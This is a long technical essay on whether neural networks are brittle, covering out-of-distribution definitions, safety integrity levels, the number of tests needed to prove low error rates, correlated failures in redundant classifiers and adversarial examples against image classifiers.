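Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) found in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* that with more than about 100 dimensions, a new example almost never falls inside the convex hull of any training set of realistic size. In one experiment, they used only a patch from the centre of each picture and gradually enlarged it. The share of test pictures inside the hull shrank exponentially as the patch grew, and became negligible long before the patch covered the whole picture.

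To see why, suppose pictures can differ from the typical picture in several respects, such as brightness and tilt, each measured from −1 to 1 with 0 as typical. For each respect, the training set has one picture at −1 and one at 1, both typical in every other way. If there are two respects, the hull is a diamond that fills half of the square of possible pictures. With three, it fills a sixth of the cube, and with ten, it fills less than a three-millionth of the possible space.

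A picture is inside this hull only if its deviations, ignoring plus and minus signs, add up to no more than 1. If a new picture deviates by 0.2 in each of three respects, the total is 0.6 and the picture is inside. With ten respects, the total is 2 and the picture is outside, although no single deviation is large. Real photographs deviate a little in a great many respects.

More training pictures would help, but the training set would have to be enormous. Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem about points scattered evenly in a d-dimensional ball. When d is large, a new point usually falls inside the hull only if the training set has more than about 2^(d/2)/d points. For 100 dimensions that is roughly 11 trillion, whereas the ImageNet training set has about a million pictures.

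In *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, Yousefzadeh (2021) measured how far each test picture is from the convex hull of the training set by searching for the closest weighted average of training pictures. Every CIFAR-10 test picture was outside the hull, but only moderately. The farthest was about 3,500 units away, roughly a quarter of the distance between the two most dissimilar training pictures. Points with random pixel values were much farther out.

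If a network's bounds are the convex hull of its training images in pixel space, nearly every test image it gets right lies outside them. The claim that networks break outside their bounds is then false, and the claim that they work well inside is almost impossible to check, because almost no new images fall there.

### Hulls inside the network

Pixels may be the wrong numbers to test. A network's layers turn them into other lists of numbers, and by the last layer before the answer, the classes are usually easy to separate. Balestriero and colleagues also tested such lists, keeping 10, 20 or 30 numbers at random from the 512 that a network produced for each picture. With 10 numbers, at least 90% of the test pictures from each of three collections were inside the hull. With 30, 14% of the handwritten digits were inside, and no more than about 1% of the photographs.

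Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that the numbers in a layer do not vary independently, so counting them overstates how many dimensions the network uses. Similarly, a map gives each village on a winding road two coordinates, but a single number, the distance along the road, is enough to fix its position. A village halfway along the road lies between the two ends by that measure, but on the map it is off the straight line that joins them, and so outside their hull.

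To find how few numbers a classifier needs, Bonnasse-Gahot trained small networks, each with 128 numbers in its last hidden layer, on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. A second network, an autoencoder, compressed these into 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers and rebuilt an approximation of the original 128 from them. The shorter list was enough if the classifier did as well with the rebuilt numbers as with the originals. Eight numbers were enough, and in some cases four. At these sizes, nearly all test pictures fell inside the convex hull of the training pictures, but with 16 numbers only about half did.

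The classifier is the same whether the autoencoder uses 8 numbers or 16, and its accuracy hardly changes. So whether half of the test pictures are in bounds depends on a setting in the researcher's measuring tool.

The version with 16 numbers left many pictures on each side of the hull, so the two groups could be compared. Distance to the nearest training picture was a better predictor of the classifier's accuracy than whether the picture was inside the hull. The classifier made more errors on pictures inside the hull but far from any training picture, and was likely to be right on those just outside it but close to a training picture. The main exceptions were the CIFAR-10 networks with the simpler of two designs, which performed poorly anyway. The networks were small and the tasks easy, but the result suggests that unfamiliarity is a matter of degree.

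Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, thinks that both sides are probably right, because most predictions are outside the hull of the raw data but close to interpolation on the manifold, the curved surface of fewer dimensions on which natural images are thought to lie. Freeborn adds that networks are probably poor at extrapolating beyond this surface. Networks would then have a plateau and a cliff after all, provided that someone could tell in advance which inputs are on the surface.

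An experiment that Freeborn describes shows how hard this can be, because whether a number is in bounds depends on how the experimenter encodes it. Gary Marcus, a critic of deep learning, trained a small network to repeat whatever number it received, using only even numbers. It did well on other even numbers nearby but gave nonsense for odd ones. If the network receives each number as a quantity, 7 is well inside the hull because it lies between 6 and 8. But if it receives binary digits, 7 is outside, because every even number ends in 0 and every odd number ends in 1.

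### The training distribution

Lohn used the training distribution as the bounds, and treated "design bounds" as perfectly in-distribution sampling. This works well for a held-out test set but is harder to apply to a single picture. A distribution describes how often each kind of picture turns up, and that frequency can keep getting smaller without reaching a cutoff. Snow is presumably within the bounds if it appears in one training photograph in a thousand, but this is less clear if it appears in one in a million.

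*Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compares this to the sorites paradox, an ancient puzzle in which removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else, but removing enough grains does. Similarly, no exact amount of difference makes a picture OOD. Researchers often count a picture as OOD if its label is not among the training classes. Under this rule, an "African bush elephant" can be OOD for a network that has learned "African elephant".

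Long and colleagues proposed measuring the amount of difference instead. They compared pictures from ImageNet-21K, a very large collection, with ImageNet-1K, the smaller set on which many classifiers train. CLIP, a separate model that matches pictures with captions, supplied a numerical description of each picture, which they split into one part for content and another for style. They then measured the distance to the nearest ImageNet-1K picture in each part. Eight levels of content and eight of style gave 64 groups. The content ranged from unfamiliar subspecies of familiar animals to objects such as gaskets, and the style ranged from sharp colour photographs to coarse monochrome ones.

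They then ran eight programs for detecting unfamiliar inputs on these groups, and most showed no obvious jump in success as the content became less familiar. For six of the eight, the correlation between the content level and the program's success was 0.97 or 0.98. A perfectly steady rise would give 1, and a single jump halfway up the scale would give 0.87. The experiment does not measure how steeply a classifier's own accuracy falls, because many of these pictures show things for which the classifier has no correct label.

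Measuring distance still requires deciding which differences count. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argued in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space* that the differences that count depend on what the network learned to tell apart. ImageNet-1K has many classes for dog breeds, so it makes sense to treat a new breed as OOD for a network trained on it. CIFAR-10 has one class for all dogs, so a network trained on it doesn't need to distinguish breeds.

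Their mathematical argument is easiest to follow for a simple classifier that draws straight boundaries between classes. Each class is a cluster of points with a centre, μ₁, μ₂ and so on. After training, the classifier responds only to the directions in which the centres differ, which are the combinations of μ₁ − μ₂, μ₂ − μ₃ and so on. Moving an input in any other direction, however far, doesn't change the output. A network can therefore classify a picture correctly even if it is very different from all the training data, as long as it differs only in ways that don't affect the output.

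The argument also explains why irrelevant details can matter. If the training pictures show cows on grass and camels on sand, the two centres differ in background as well as in the shape of the animal, so the classifier will respond to grass. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (Krueger et al., 2020) mentions a real network of this kind that failed to recognise cows on a beach. The training pictures for such a network may include both cows and beaches but no cows on beaches.

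### Which part of the distribution has changed

"Outside the training distribution" can mean several things, and a network may be outside in one respect and inside in another. Let X be the input and Y the correct answer. An invented network that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays could face any of these changes:

- **Inputs.** The hospital buys a scanner that makes grainier pictures. The mix of pictures, P(X), changes, but the right diagnosis for a given picture does not. Researchers call this covariate shift.
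- **Label frequencies.** The hospital starts screening healthy people, so pneumonia becomes rarer. P(Y) changes, although pneumonia looks the same as before. This is label shift.
- **The relation between them.** A new disease causes the same shadows on the lungs but needs a different label. P(Y|X), the probability of each answer given the picture, changes. This is concept shift, and comparing the new pictures with the old ones might not reveal it.

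Label shift can look like a failure on one measure but not on another. Suppose the network raises an alarm for 90% of patients with pneumonia and for 10% of those without. When one patient in ten has pneumonia, 1,000 patients produce 90 correct alarms and 90 false ones. When only one in a hundred has it, they produce 9 correct alarms and 99 false ones. Accuracy is 90% in both cases, but the share of alarms that are correct falls from a half to a twelfth, so a doctor who responds to the alarms might well say that the system had broken.

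Krueger and colleagues also use a kind of hull that avoids the problem with high dimensions. It is formed from whole sources of training data, such as hospitals, and contains every blend of them. With only a few sources, it has few dimensions. A model's average error on a blend is the weighted average of its errors on the sources, so it can't exceed the error on the worst source.

For example, suppose the training data comes from two hospitals that differ only in how often they use portable scanners. At the first, 20% of X-rays come from a portable scanner and the network's error rate is 6%. At the second, 40% do and the error rate is 8%. Any blend of the two has an error rate between 6% and 8%. A third hospital that uses portable scanners for 60% of its X-rays is outside the hull, but its error rate would be 10%, which continues the trend. The highest possible error rate would be 14%, at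 a hospital that used only portable scanners.

A change in the proportions of each kind of picture therefore cannot by itself make a network fail suddenly, since the error rate rises in a straight line and stops at the rate for the most difficult kind. If a network does fail suddenly as conditions move away from its training data, something else must have changed, such as the pictures themselves or their correct labels.

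### Models with secret training data

Even a perfect definition of the training distribution would be hard to apply to the largest models, because developers often keep the data secret. Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *OODBench* when they tested vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. They could not simply look for categories missing from the training data, because such models learn from vast, loosely labelled collections with no fixed list of categories.

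They looked instead for objects that were present in a picture but had little to do with the main scene or had an unusual form. CLIP and a similar model, BLIP-2, scored how well the name of each object matched the picture. If both models gave a name a very low score or ranked a different name above it, the pair of picture and object went into a hard OOD group. If only one did, the pair went into a simple OOD group. The final test had about 40,000 of these pairs, each with a question about whether the object was in the picture.

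GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, correctly answered 92% of the questions about ordinary pairs, 73% about the simple group and 65% about the hard group. Guessing would get 50%. Google's Gemini scored within two percentage points of GPT-4o on all three.

Lin and colleagues used different evidence for different models to show that the pairs were OOD. Where they could search the training data, they looked for matching pairs of pictures and text and reported negligible overlap. For closed models such as GPT-4o, they relied on the drop in accuracy. The drop was statistically significant and within the range of the drops for open models, so they concluded that the pairs were OOD for the closed models too.

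This inference causes trouble for anyone who wants to test the two-part definition. If poor performance is what shows that an input is out of bounds, the bounds are in effect

B = {x : the model gives the right answer to x}.

If B is the set of inputs a model handles well, then every model works well inside B and fails outside it. This is true even of a program that answers yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, if B is the set of questions it happened to get right. The claim that a model "breaks outside its bounds" is then true by definition, and no experiment could count against it.

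Lin and colleagues note that some research on detecting unfamiliar inputs explicitly defines misclassified examples as OOD and correctly classified ones as in-distribution. That makes sense when the aim is to catch errors, because a wrong answer can do harm whether or not the input was familiar. But if OOD is defined by misclassification, it can't explain why the model failed.

The experiment is less circular than the inference, because Lin and colleagues did not use GPT-4o's answers to choose the pairs. However, objects that two models can barely find are likely to be difficult for a third, even if its training data contained many similar pictures. For example, a half-hidden cup at the edge of a street scene is hard to spot but not unusual. The results also influenced how the pairs were grouped. Lin and colleagues tried using one to four scoring models and settled on two, partly because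 the tested models did worst on the pairs that two selected. They took the lower accuracy as a sign that these pairs better matched what is OOD.

Researchers could make the test stronger by choosing the unfamiliar pictures for a reason unrelated to difficulty, such as their coming from a new type of camera. They could also ask people the same questions, to measure how much of the drop is due to pictures that are hard to read.

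### A written specification

Engineers can write the bounds down instead of guessing what was in the training data. A driverless car's operational design domain (ODD) describes the conditions in which its maker intends it to drive itself. An ODD might allow only mapped city streets, in daylight, at up to 50 km/h and without snow. Engineers can check whether a trip is inside that ODD using a map, a clock, a speedometer and a weather report, none of which depends on the network that recognises pedestrians.

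Such limits can make a system safer without any change to the network. Lohn mentions keeping autonomous vehicles in sunny, dry regions so that they face dangerous situations less often. But his "design bounds" were the bounds of the training distribution, which can differ considerably from an ODD. A maker might train a network on millions of snowy pictures and still forbid driving in snow, or allow driving at dusk after training on only a few pictures taken at dusk.

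The ODD records what the designers intend, so it need not match the conditions in which the network works. The car may drive well in light snow but fail on a clear afternoon when low sun shines into the camera. Similarly, a list of permitted roads, speeds and weather would not have ruled out the situation in which the driverless shuttle could not get out of the way of a reversing truck, and designers can exclude only the situations they think of.

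A list of permitted conditions also leaves out how often each one occurs. As with the night pictures from the game reserve, a network's overall accuracy can be much lower in a city with more traffic at dusk, even if the ODD allows driving at any hour. A network therefore has no single accuracy within the ODD until someone specifies how often each condition occurs.

Makers also choose where to put the limit. As with the tolerance in Bush and colleagues' ratio, a more cautious limit can make the same network look less brittle. Judging brittleness by the ODD may suit a regulator, who has to approve the car together with its limits, but it is a poor way to compare networks.

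### Bounds that allow a test

A fair test of the two-part definition needs bounds that someone can apply before seeing the network's answers, with enough realistic inputs on both sides. Bounds based on failure can't be applied until the answers are known, and the hull of the pixels doesn't leave enough realistic inputs on both sides. A hull inside the network might meet both conditions, but only if the researcher fixes the layer and the number of dimensions in advance. Even then, the results would be hard to apply to networks used on roads or in hospitals.

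The training distribution is a testable bound when the test compares whole collections, such as X-rays from the hospitals that supplied the training data and X-rays from a different hospital. It works less well for deciding whether a single picture is within bounds. An operational design domain (ODD) can classify individual situations, so it is the most practical choice for a product, as long as the tester also states how often each condition occurs. The two tests measure different things, because a network can do badly at a new hospital that its ODD allows.

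Where no boundary is convincing, researchers can measure how accuracy changes as inputs get further from the training data. The second half of the definition then becomes a claim about the shape of the accuracy curve, and a sharp fall anywhere on it would count as evidence for brittleness. For the first half, researchers still have to decide which part of the curve counts as normal use.

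## How reliable networks are within their bounds

Lohn tested the first half of the definition, good performance within the bounds, by comparing the in-distribution failure rates of neural networks with the rates that safety engineers tolerate in aircraft, cars and industrial plants.

### Safety integrity levels

Safety standards grade each function of a machine by how much harm its failure could do. A higher grade means a lower tolerable failure rate. IEC 61508, a standard used in many industries, calls these grades safety integrity levels (SILs).

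Carmakers rate how badly a failure could injure someone, how often a car is in a situation where that could happen, and how easily the driver could keep control. They combine the three ratings into a level from A to D. According to Lohn, an airbag that inflates for no reason belongs to level D, the strictest, and the loss of both rear lights to level A. He puts the tolerable failure rate at about one in 100 million hours (10⁻⁸ per hour) for level D and one in a million hours (10⁻⁶ per hour) for level A.

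Aviation's permitted failure rates range more widely, from 10⁻³ per hour for minor systems to 10⁻⁹ for the most critical ones. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that the strictest figure comes from an overall aim of less than one accident from system failures in 10 million flight hours. If a large aircraft has about 100 failures that could cause a fatal accident, each is allowed a hundredth of that rate, or one in a billion hours.

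IEC 61508 has one scale for functions in frequent or continuous use and another for functions that rarely have to act. PR electronics, a maker of industrial equipment, gives these bands:

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Failures per use |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |

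Lohn gives only the upper end of each band, which is the worst rate that still qualifies. Quoting the lower end would make the same level look ten times stricter. For aviation, Sofema Aviation (2024), a training company, lists boundaries of 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. The loosest of these is a hundred times stricter than the 10⁻³ that Lohn gives for minor systems, so using his figure sets a more lenient standard for neural networks.

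The per-use scale is easy to misapply. According to Pepperl+Fuchs, a sensor manufacturer, it covers only functions that have to act at most once a year. An emergency shut-off valve might qualify, but a camera that monitors the road does not.

Regulators don't approve software on these numbers alone. Lohn quotes the aviation software standard DO-178C, which states that the likelihood of a software error "cannot be quantified in the same way as for random hardware failures". Similarly, the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on aircraft systems, *AC 25.1309-1B*, says that numbers in general should supplement engineering judgement, not replace it. Since reviewers can't read a neural network's decisions in its code, they have to rely more on its measured failure rate. Lohn used the levels only as a rough guide to the size of the problem.

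### Ten images a second

Lohn imagined a classifier that processes ten images a second, or 36,000 an hour. If it may fail at most once in 1,000 hours, his loosest level for aviation, the tolerable error rate per image is

10⁻³ / 36,000 ≈ 2.8 × 10⁻⁸.

That is one error in 36 million images, or an accuracy of 0.99999997. His loosest level for cars is a thousand times stricter.

The best ImageNet classifiers of 2020 fell far short of the target of one error per 1,000 hours. Their first guess was right for somewhat under 90% of the test images, and the right label was among their first five guesses for a percentage in the upper 90s. Even with an error rate of 2%, a classifier processing ten images a second would make 720 errors an hour, which is 720,000 times the target rate. To meet the target, it could process only one image every 20 hours.

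The calculation overstates the failure rate in two ways. It counts every wrong label as a failure, but the hourly limits in IEC 61508 apply only to dangerous failures, and mistaking one dog breed for another will rarely hurt anyone. It also treats each image as a separate event, but consecutive images from a camera are nearly identical, so one confusing object may cause a long run of errors that an engineer would count as a single failure.

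Suppose that only one error in a thousand is dangerous and that errors come in runs of 100 images, or ten seconds. The 720 errors an hour then amount to 0.0072 dangerous failures an hour. This is about seven times the rate allowed at the loosest aviation level and 7,200 times the rate allowed at the loosest car level. Under these invented but fairly generous assumptions, better engineering could close the gap for the least critical aircraft systems. For anything more critical, Lohn is right that the gap spans orders of magnitude.

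### Errors in the answer key

Some of the errors counted in a test score come from faulty labels. If a photograph shows a desk with a laptop and a mug, and its label is "mug", a classifier that answers "laptop" is marked wrong even though its answer is sensible. By 2020 researchers had published a revised set of ImageNet labels that allows several answers per picture.

But bad labels can't explain a gap this large. If they caused nine out of ten errors, the classifier would still make 72 real errors an hour, which is 72,000 times Lohn's limit. A later classifier that made a tenth as many real errors would still be at 7,200 times the limit. Progress on ImageNet since 2020 therefore makes little difference to the comparison, unless it has been far larger than the test can measure.

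The accuracy of the labels matters much more for models with very high scores. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, cleaned up samples from fifteen older benchmarks that most researchers regarded as solved. They gave each question to several language models and checked by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. They then corrected wrong answers and removed questions that nobody could fairly answer, such as a school maths problem that gave the number of cattle stalls as ten at the start and twenty at the end.

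The share of apparent errors that came from faulty questions varied widely between benchmarks. It was 93% on one set of simple maths problems, 48% on GSM8K (a popular set of harder ones), 10% on questions about what a pronoun refers to, and zero on two sets of computer-generated logic puzzles. It is therefore unsafe to assume that the last few errors on a benchmark are all "label noise" or all real mistakes by the model.

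Later checks support this. In *VeRA* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted all 1,319 GSM8K test questions and then a rewritten version of each. The number that both models missed fell from 28 to 10, which suggests that many of the shared misses came from flawed questions. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (2026) audited 58 persistent errors on a test of medical calculations and attributed 19 to wrong reference answers or faulty grading and 29 to the model. The other ten were too ambiguous to classify. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* reports that agents, which are language models that carry out tasks over many steps, also look safer and more predictable on tasks free of grading errors.

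### Errors on easy questions

The models still made real errors on the cleaned questions. Vendrow and colleagues tested 24 models, and on average across five categories of text questions, the best, OpenAI's o1, got 0.75% wrong and the worst got 11% wrong. Most of the models failed a question about someone who stirs coffee with a pen and finds that "it got full of ink". They had to choose whether "it" meant the coffee or the pen, which a person could do almost without thinking.

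Those models date from early 2025 or before. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 much newer ones on 544 elementary tasks, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture without steam rising from them. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 97.8% correct on a single try. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and the test also measures how likely a model is to answer all four correctly on four tries each. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 92.4% on this stricter measure. The weakest model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, scored 68.7% on a single try and 18.6% on the stricter measure.

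These failure rates are higher than ordinary easy questions would produce, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of a panel of earlier models had failed it. Outsiders cannot tell whether the questions are in-distribution, because the training data is secret. But the questions fall within any bounds that a user would recognise, since people often ask chatbots about pictures like these.

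Vision is still the weakest area. Visual errors, such as miscounting objects or misjudging where an arrow points, made up 73% of the wrong answers. Models are not fully reliable with text either. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) found that frontier models from early 2026 made a significant number of mistakes when adding two long numbers, which a pocket calculator does correctly as long as the numbers fit on its display.

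### The cost of proof

A network that met Lohn's target would still have to prove it. If a network's true error rate is p, the chance that it gets n independent images right in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A long run without errors makes high values of p implausible. To find the highest value that is still credible at the usual 95% confidence level, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

For small p, taking logarithms gives np ≈ 3. With no failures in n trials, the upper limit on the error rate is therefore about 3/n.

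Demonstrating an error rate of 2.8 × 10⁻⁸ takes about 110 million test images, roughly a hundred times as many as the ImageNet training set contains, and the network must classify every one correctly. A single error raises the requirement to about 170 million. Near-identical frames from the same video don't count as separate trials. The labels also have to be as accurate as the network, or someone has to check by hand every case where the two disagree.

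By the same rule, showing that a system meets the loosest aviation level takes 3,000 hours of operation without a failure, which is feasible. For the loosest car level, it takes 3 million hours, or about 340 years for a single vehicle. The system must also stay unchanged throughout the test. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) warn in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that evidence may expire when the developer changes the model, its instructions or its tools, so a company that updates its software every month may never finish the test.

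A perfect score on a small benchmark doesn't rule out occasional errors. In tests by Vendrow and colleagues, o1 made no errors on the 694 questions in the four easiest sets of maths problems, but by the same rule, its error rate on such problems could still be as high as 0.43%.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, used far more trials. They turned school maths problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers, and generated about 100,000 versions of each. Three fairly small language models answered every version many times, and Kim and colleagues took the majority answer. On a problem about fish, the majority answer was wrong for between 0.025% and 0.061% of versions. That error rate is low by the standards of most benchmarks, but it is still about 10,000 times Lohn's limit.

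Measuring a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ to within about 10% would take about 10 million trials. For a model that had no failures in a million trials, Kim and colleagues put the upper limit at 5.3 × 10⁻⁶. This is higher than the 3 × 10⁻⁶ given by the rule of 3/n because they used a stricter confidence level of 99%. They also got the million results by sampling repeatedly from a stored pool of answers, so the limit is somewhat less certain than one based on a million fresh answers.

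Testers can run fewer trials by concentrating on inputs likely to cause failures. If they test a certain kind of input 100 times as often as it would normally occur, they count each failure on it as a hundredth of a failure. In the best case, this method reduced the number of trials 156-fold, because one value in the problem accounted for 81% of the failures. In most cases the reduction was less than twentyfold, and it was close to nothing where failures were spread out. Testers also have to find some failures before they know where to concentrate, so the method helps little with a network that has not yet failed.

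For some tasks, researchers can test every input. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (Sato, 2026) tested multiplication in order of size and found that GPT-5.2, answering directly without a calculator, got every product right for numbers up to 126. It then answered 10,314 for 127 × 82, when the correct product is 10,414. Because all 15,876 products up to the limit were tested, no statistical estimate is needed for them, but the result holds only for one wording of the question. Changing the wording for a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B, moved its limit between 26 and 43. Image recognition has to be tested on samples because nobody can list every photograph a car's camera might take.

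### Compared with whom?

One reply to Lohn is that how well a network performs should be judged against the alternatives. Nobody knows how to write rules that recognise a thousand kinds of object in a photograph, so a network that gets 98% right performs very well by comparison. Lohn conceded that a failure rate of one in a million was perhaps an unfair goal for such a task.

Networks also compare well with people on the questions from Kelly and colleagues. Four people attempted each of the 136 original questions in the final test, using only pen and paper, and were right 90.8% of the time. Twelve of the 18 models scored higher on a single try. The selection of questions favoured people, because a question was included only if at least one earlier model got it wrong and at least three of the four people got it right. Some of the human mistakes were probably careless and would be avoided if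 lives were at stake, but people make careless mistakes in real jobs too.

The first half of the definition may well hold if the standard is human performance, but that is a poor standard for certification. According to Lohn, critical systems have developed procedures over a century to account for the mistakes people make. He also noted that human operators differ, which gives some protection against a whole fleet failing in the same way. Thousands of cars running the same network lack this protection, because if one misreads a certain road sign, the others probably will too.

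A related reply is that some tasks have no certain answer. Vendrow and colleagues removed a question about whether a baby in a photograph was wearing socks, because the picture didn't show it. An error rate of zero is impossible on such questions, and blaming the network for the errors would be unfair. But a network can abstain, and Pan and colleagues would count that as reliable behaviour. A safety function also often needs less than the exact answer. A car that can't distinguish a child from a dog ahead should brake in either case. If it can't detect whether anything is there at all, the uncertainty is real and dangerous.

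### Redundancy

The strongest reason to doubt Lohn's comparison is that safety levels apply to whole functions, and an image classifier is only one part of a function such as emergency braking. When every part has to work, engineers add up the parts' failure rates and compare the total with the limit, as Schneider Electric's *Average Frequency of Dangerous Failure* describes. Each part therefore has to fail less often than the whole function is allowed to. Parts can fail more often than that if several of them can do the same job. Lohn noted that carmakers can build a level D function from two level B components if the two are sufficiently independent.

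If two classifiers each miss 1% of pedestrians and their errors are independent, both miss the same pedestrian 0.01% of the time. With four such classifiers, the rate is 10⁻⁸, which would meet Lohn's target. These low rates depend entirely on the errors being independent.

Industrial engineers have learned not to assume it. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024), a guide from an industry group, uses a factor β for the share of failures that strike all copies at once, for example because of the same manufacturing fault. For a pair of components,

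probability that both fail ≈ independent part + β × probability that one fails.

With the failure rates in the guide, a single safety valve fails about once in 105 demands. Two fully independent valves would both fail about once in 8,200 demands. If β is 10%, as the guide assumes, both fail once in 950. For classifiers that each miss 1% of pedestrians, a β of 10% means that at least one pedestrian in a thousand is missed by all of them, however many there are.

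The results from Kelly and colleagues suggest that β is high for neural networks. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8% of questions correctly on one try and 97.9% correctly at least once in four tries. Asking again hardly helped because it nearly always failed the same questions. Different models also tend to fail together. On one question about positions in space, 15 of the 18 models, from three companies, made errors, while three closely related questions caused few errors. Pan and colleagues likewise warn against multiplying the reliabilities of agents built on the same model.

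The FAA's guidance for aircraft treats any set of failures that engineers can't show to be independent as a single failure. Designers must assume that a single failure will happen, however unlikely it is, and make sure that it isn't catastrophic. Four networks trained on similar pictures would probably count as one component under this guidance.

Redundancy works better with parts that fail for different reasons, such as a camera and a radar. People and models may also complement each other. In the tests by Kelly and colleagues, people did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. People did well on counting objects and reading text in pictures, where the models were weak. Across 19 task types, the rank correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64.

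### Driverless cars as a test

Driverless cars are a practical test of the system-level reply, because they combine fallible networks with other sensors, maps and conventional software. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 disengagements (cases where a test car left autonomous mode) from four companies in California between December 2017 and November 2019. If cars made image errors at the ImageNet rate and each error caused a disengagement, a single car would have 479 disengagements in under an hour. Nearly all perception errors must therefore have been harmless, or other parts of the system must have compensated for them.

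This supports the view that a component's error rate can be a very misleading guide to the failure rate of the whole system. It doesn't show that the cars were safe, because a disengagement is not a crash and some of the reliability came from drivers who could take over during these tests. Events per mile fell over the two years for Cruise and Pony AI but showed no clear trend for Waymo or Zoox.

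Crashes of cars operating without a human driver are the better measure of reliability, and the rule of 3/n applies to them as well. To show with 95% confidence that its fleet averages fewer than one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a company must drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash. Less serious crashes are more common, so their rate can be estimated from fewer miles, but a low rate of minor collisions doesn't guarantee a low rate of deaths.

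### Unreliable or brittle

A component that often fails within its bounds is unreliable, and the two-part definition doesn't count an unreliable component as brittle. A network that got worse within its bounds could therefore stop counting as brittle, but that would not reassure a regulator.

Keeping a system within its bounds helps with brittleness, but an unreliable component needs better accuracy or a backup that fails independently of it.

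## Errors scattered inside the bounds

The two-part definition describes a bounded region where a system works. If a network's errors all lay near the edge of that region, engineers could avoid them by keeping the system well inside. A failure rate can't show whether this would work, because it doesn't show where the errors occur. Where researchers have looked, they have often found errors very close to inputs that the same network gets right, including clear photographs of common objects.

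### Attacks on image classifiers

Since 2013, the search for adversarial examples has become a standard test of image classifiers. In the usual test on the small CIFAR-10 pictures, the attacker may change each brightness value by up to 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255, a change people often can't see. An attack program works out which changes would most reduce the network's confidence in the right label, makes them, and repeats this many times. Accuracy under attack is the share of pictures the network still labels correctly after attacks by several such programs, though a better attack might lower it further.

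A network with ordinary training can fail this test completely. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) describes one that classified 94.78% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly but none under attack. Every picture it got right therefore had a misclassified version within 8 brightness steps.

The main defence is adversarial training, in which engineers attack the network during training and teach it the right labels for the altered pictures. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 such models from a public leaderboard. The most robust CIFAR-10 model correctly labels 93.6% of unaltered pictures and 75.28% under attack. On ImageNet, where the attacker may change each value by only 4 steps, the 30 models average 73.12% on unaltered pictures and 46.69% under attack. Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on unaltered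 pictures, where the ImageNet models score 8.5 points lower on average than the same designs with ordinary training. The newest CIFAR-10 models on the leaderboard date from 2024, but in March 2026 Salvatore and colleagues still considered networks far less robust than human vision.

Adversarially trained classifiers also make errors on images further from ordinary photographs. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, studied four robust ImageNet classifiers, which keep between 42.2% and 62.3% accuracy under attack. They used an image generator to search for pictures that two of these classifiers confidently labelled differently, for example one as a lion and the other as a golden retriever. They showed 1,008 such pictures to 60 people, who chose between the two labels. Each classifier matched an individual's choice about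 half the time, whereas the majority choice of the other people matched it at least 85% of the time.

Because the two classifiers disagree on every picture, exactly one of them can match a person's choice, so the average over all the classifiers has to be 50%. The more informative result is that people did not consistently side with any of the four. A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust models that had no role in making the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

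Salvatore and colleagues offer a geometric explanation for why errors are so close. They started with random noise and adjusted it until a network classified it as, for example, a cat with more than 90% confidence. By repeating this many times, they mapped the region of possible pictures that the network classifies as cats. In the 3,072-dimensional space of CIFAR-10 pictures, the region extended in about 3,060 independent directions, compared with about 20 for real photographs of one kind of object. A region that extends in nearly every direction passes close to every point, so any photograph of a dog is close to a picture that the network confidently classifies as a cat. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions were harder to attack. This is only a correlation, but the explanation predicts it.

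### Random noise and the nearest error

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that errors so close to the original picture are to be expected, given how often networks fail on noisy pictures. Suppose every brightness value in many copies of a picture is changed by a random amount, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The network gets a fraction μ of the copies wrong, where μ is less than a half.

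The calculation is simplest for a linear classifier, which separates right answers from wrong ones with a flat boundary. Noise pushes a picture in all directions at once, but only the part of the push that points straight at the boundary can carry it across. That part follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, however many pixels the picture has. If the boundary is at distance d, the fraction of copies beyond it is Φ(−d/σ), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. Setting this equal to μ gives

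d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

If the classifier gets 1% of the noisy copies wrong, the nearest error is 2.33σ from the original picture, because Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33. A colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 brightness values, so the noise typically moves it by about σ√150,528, or 388σ. That is about 167 times the distance to the nearest error. An attacker can reach that error with such a small change because the whole change goes towards it.

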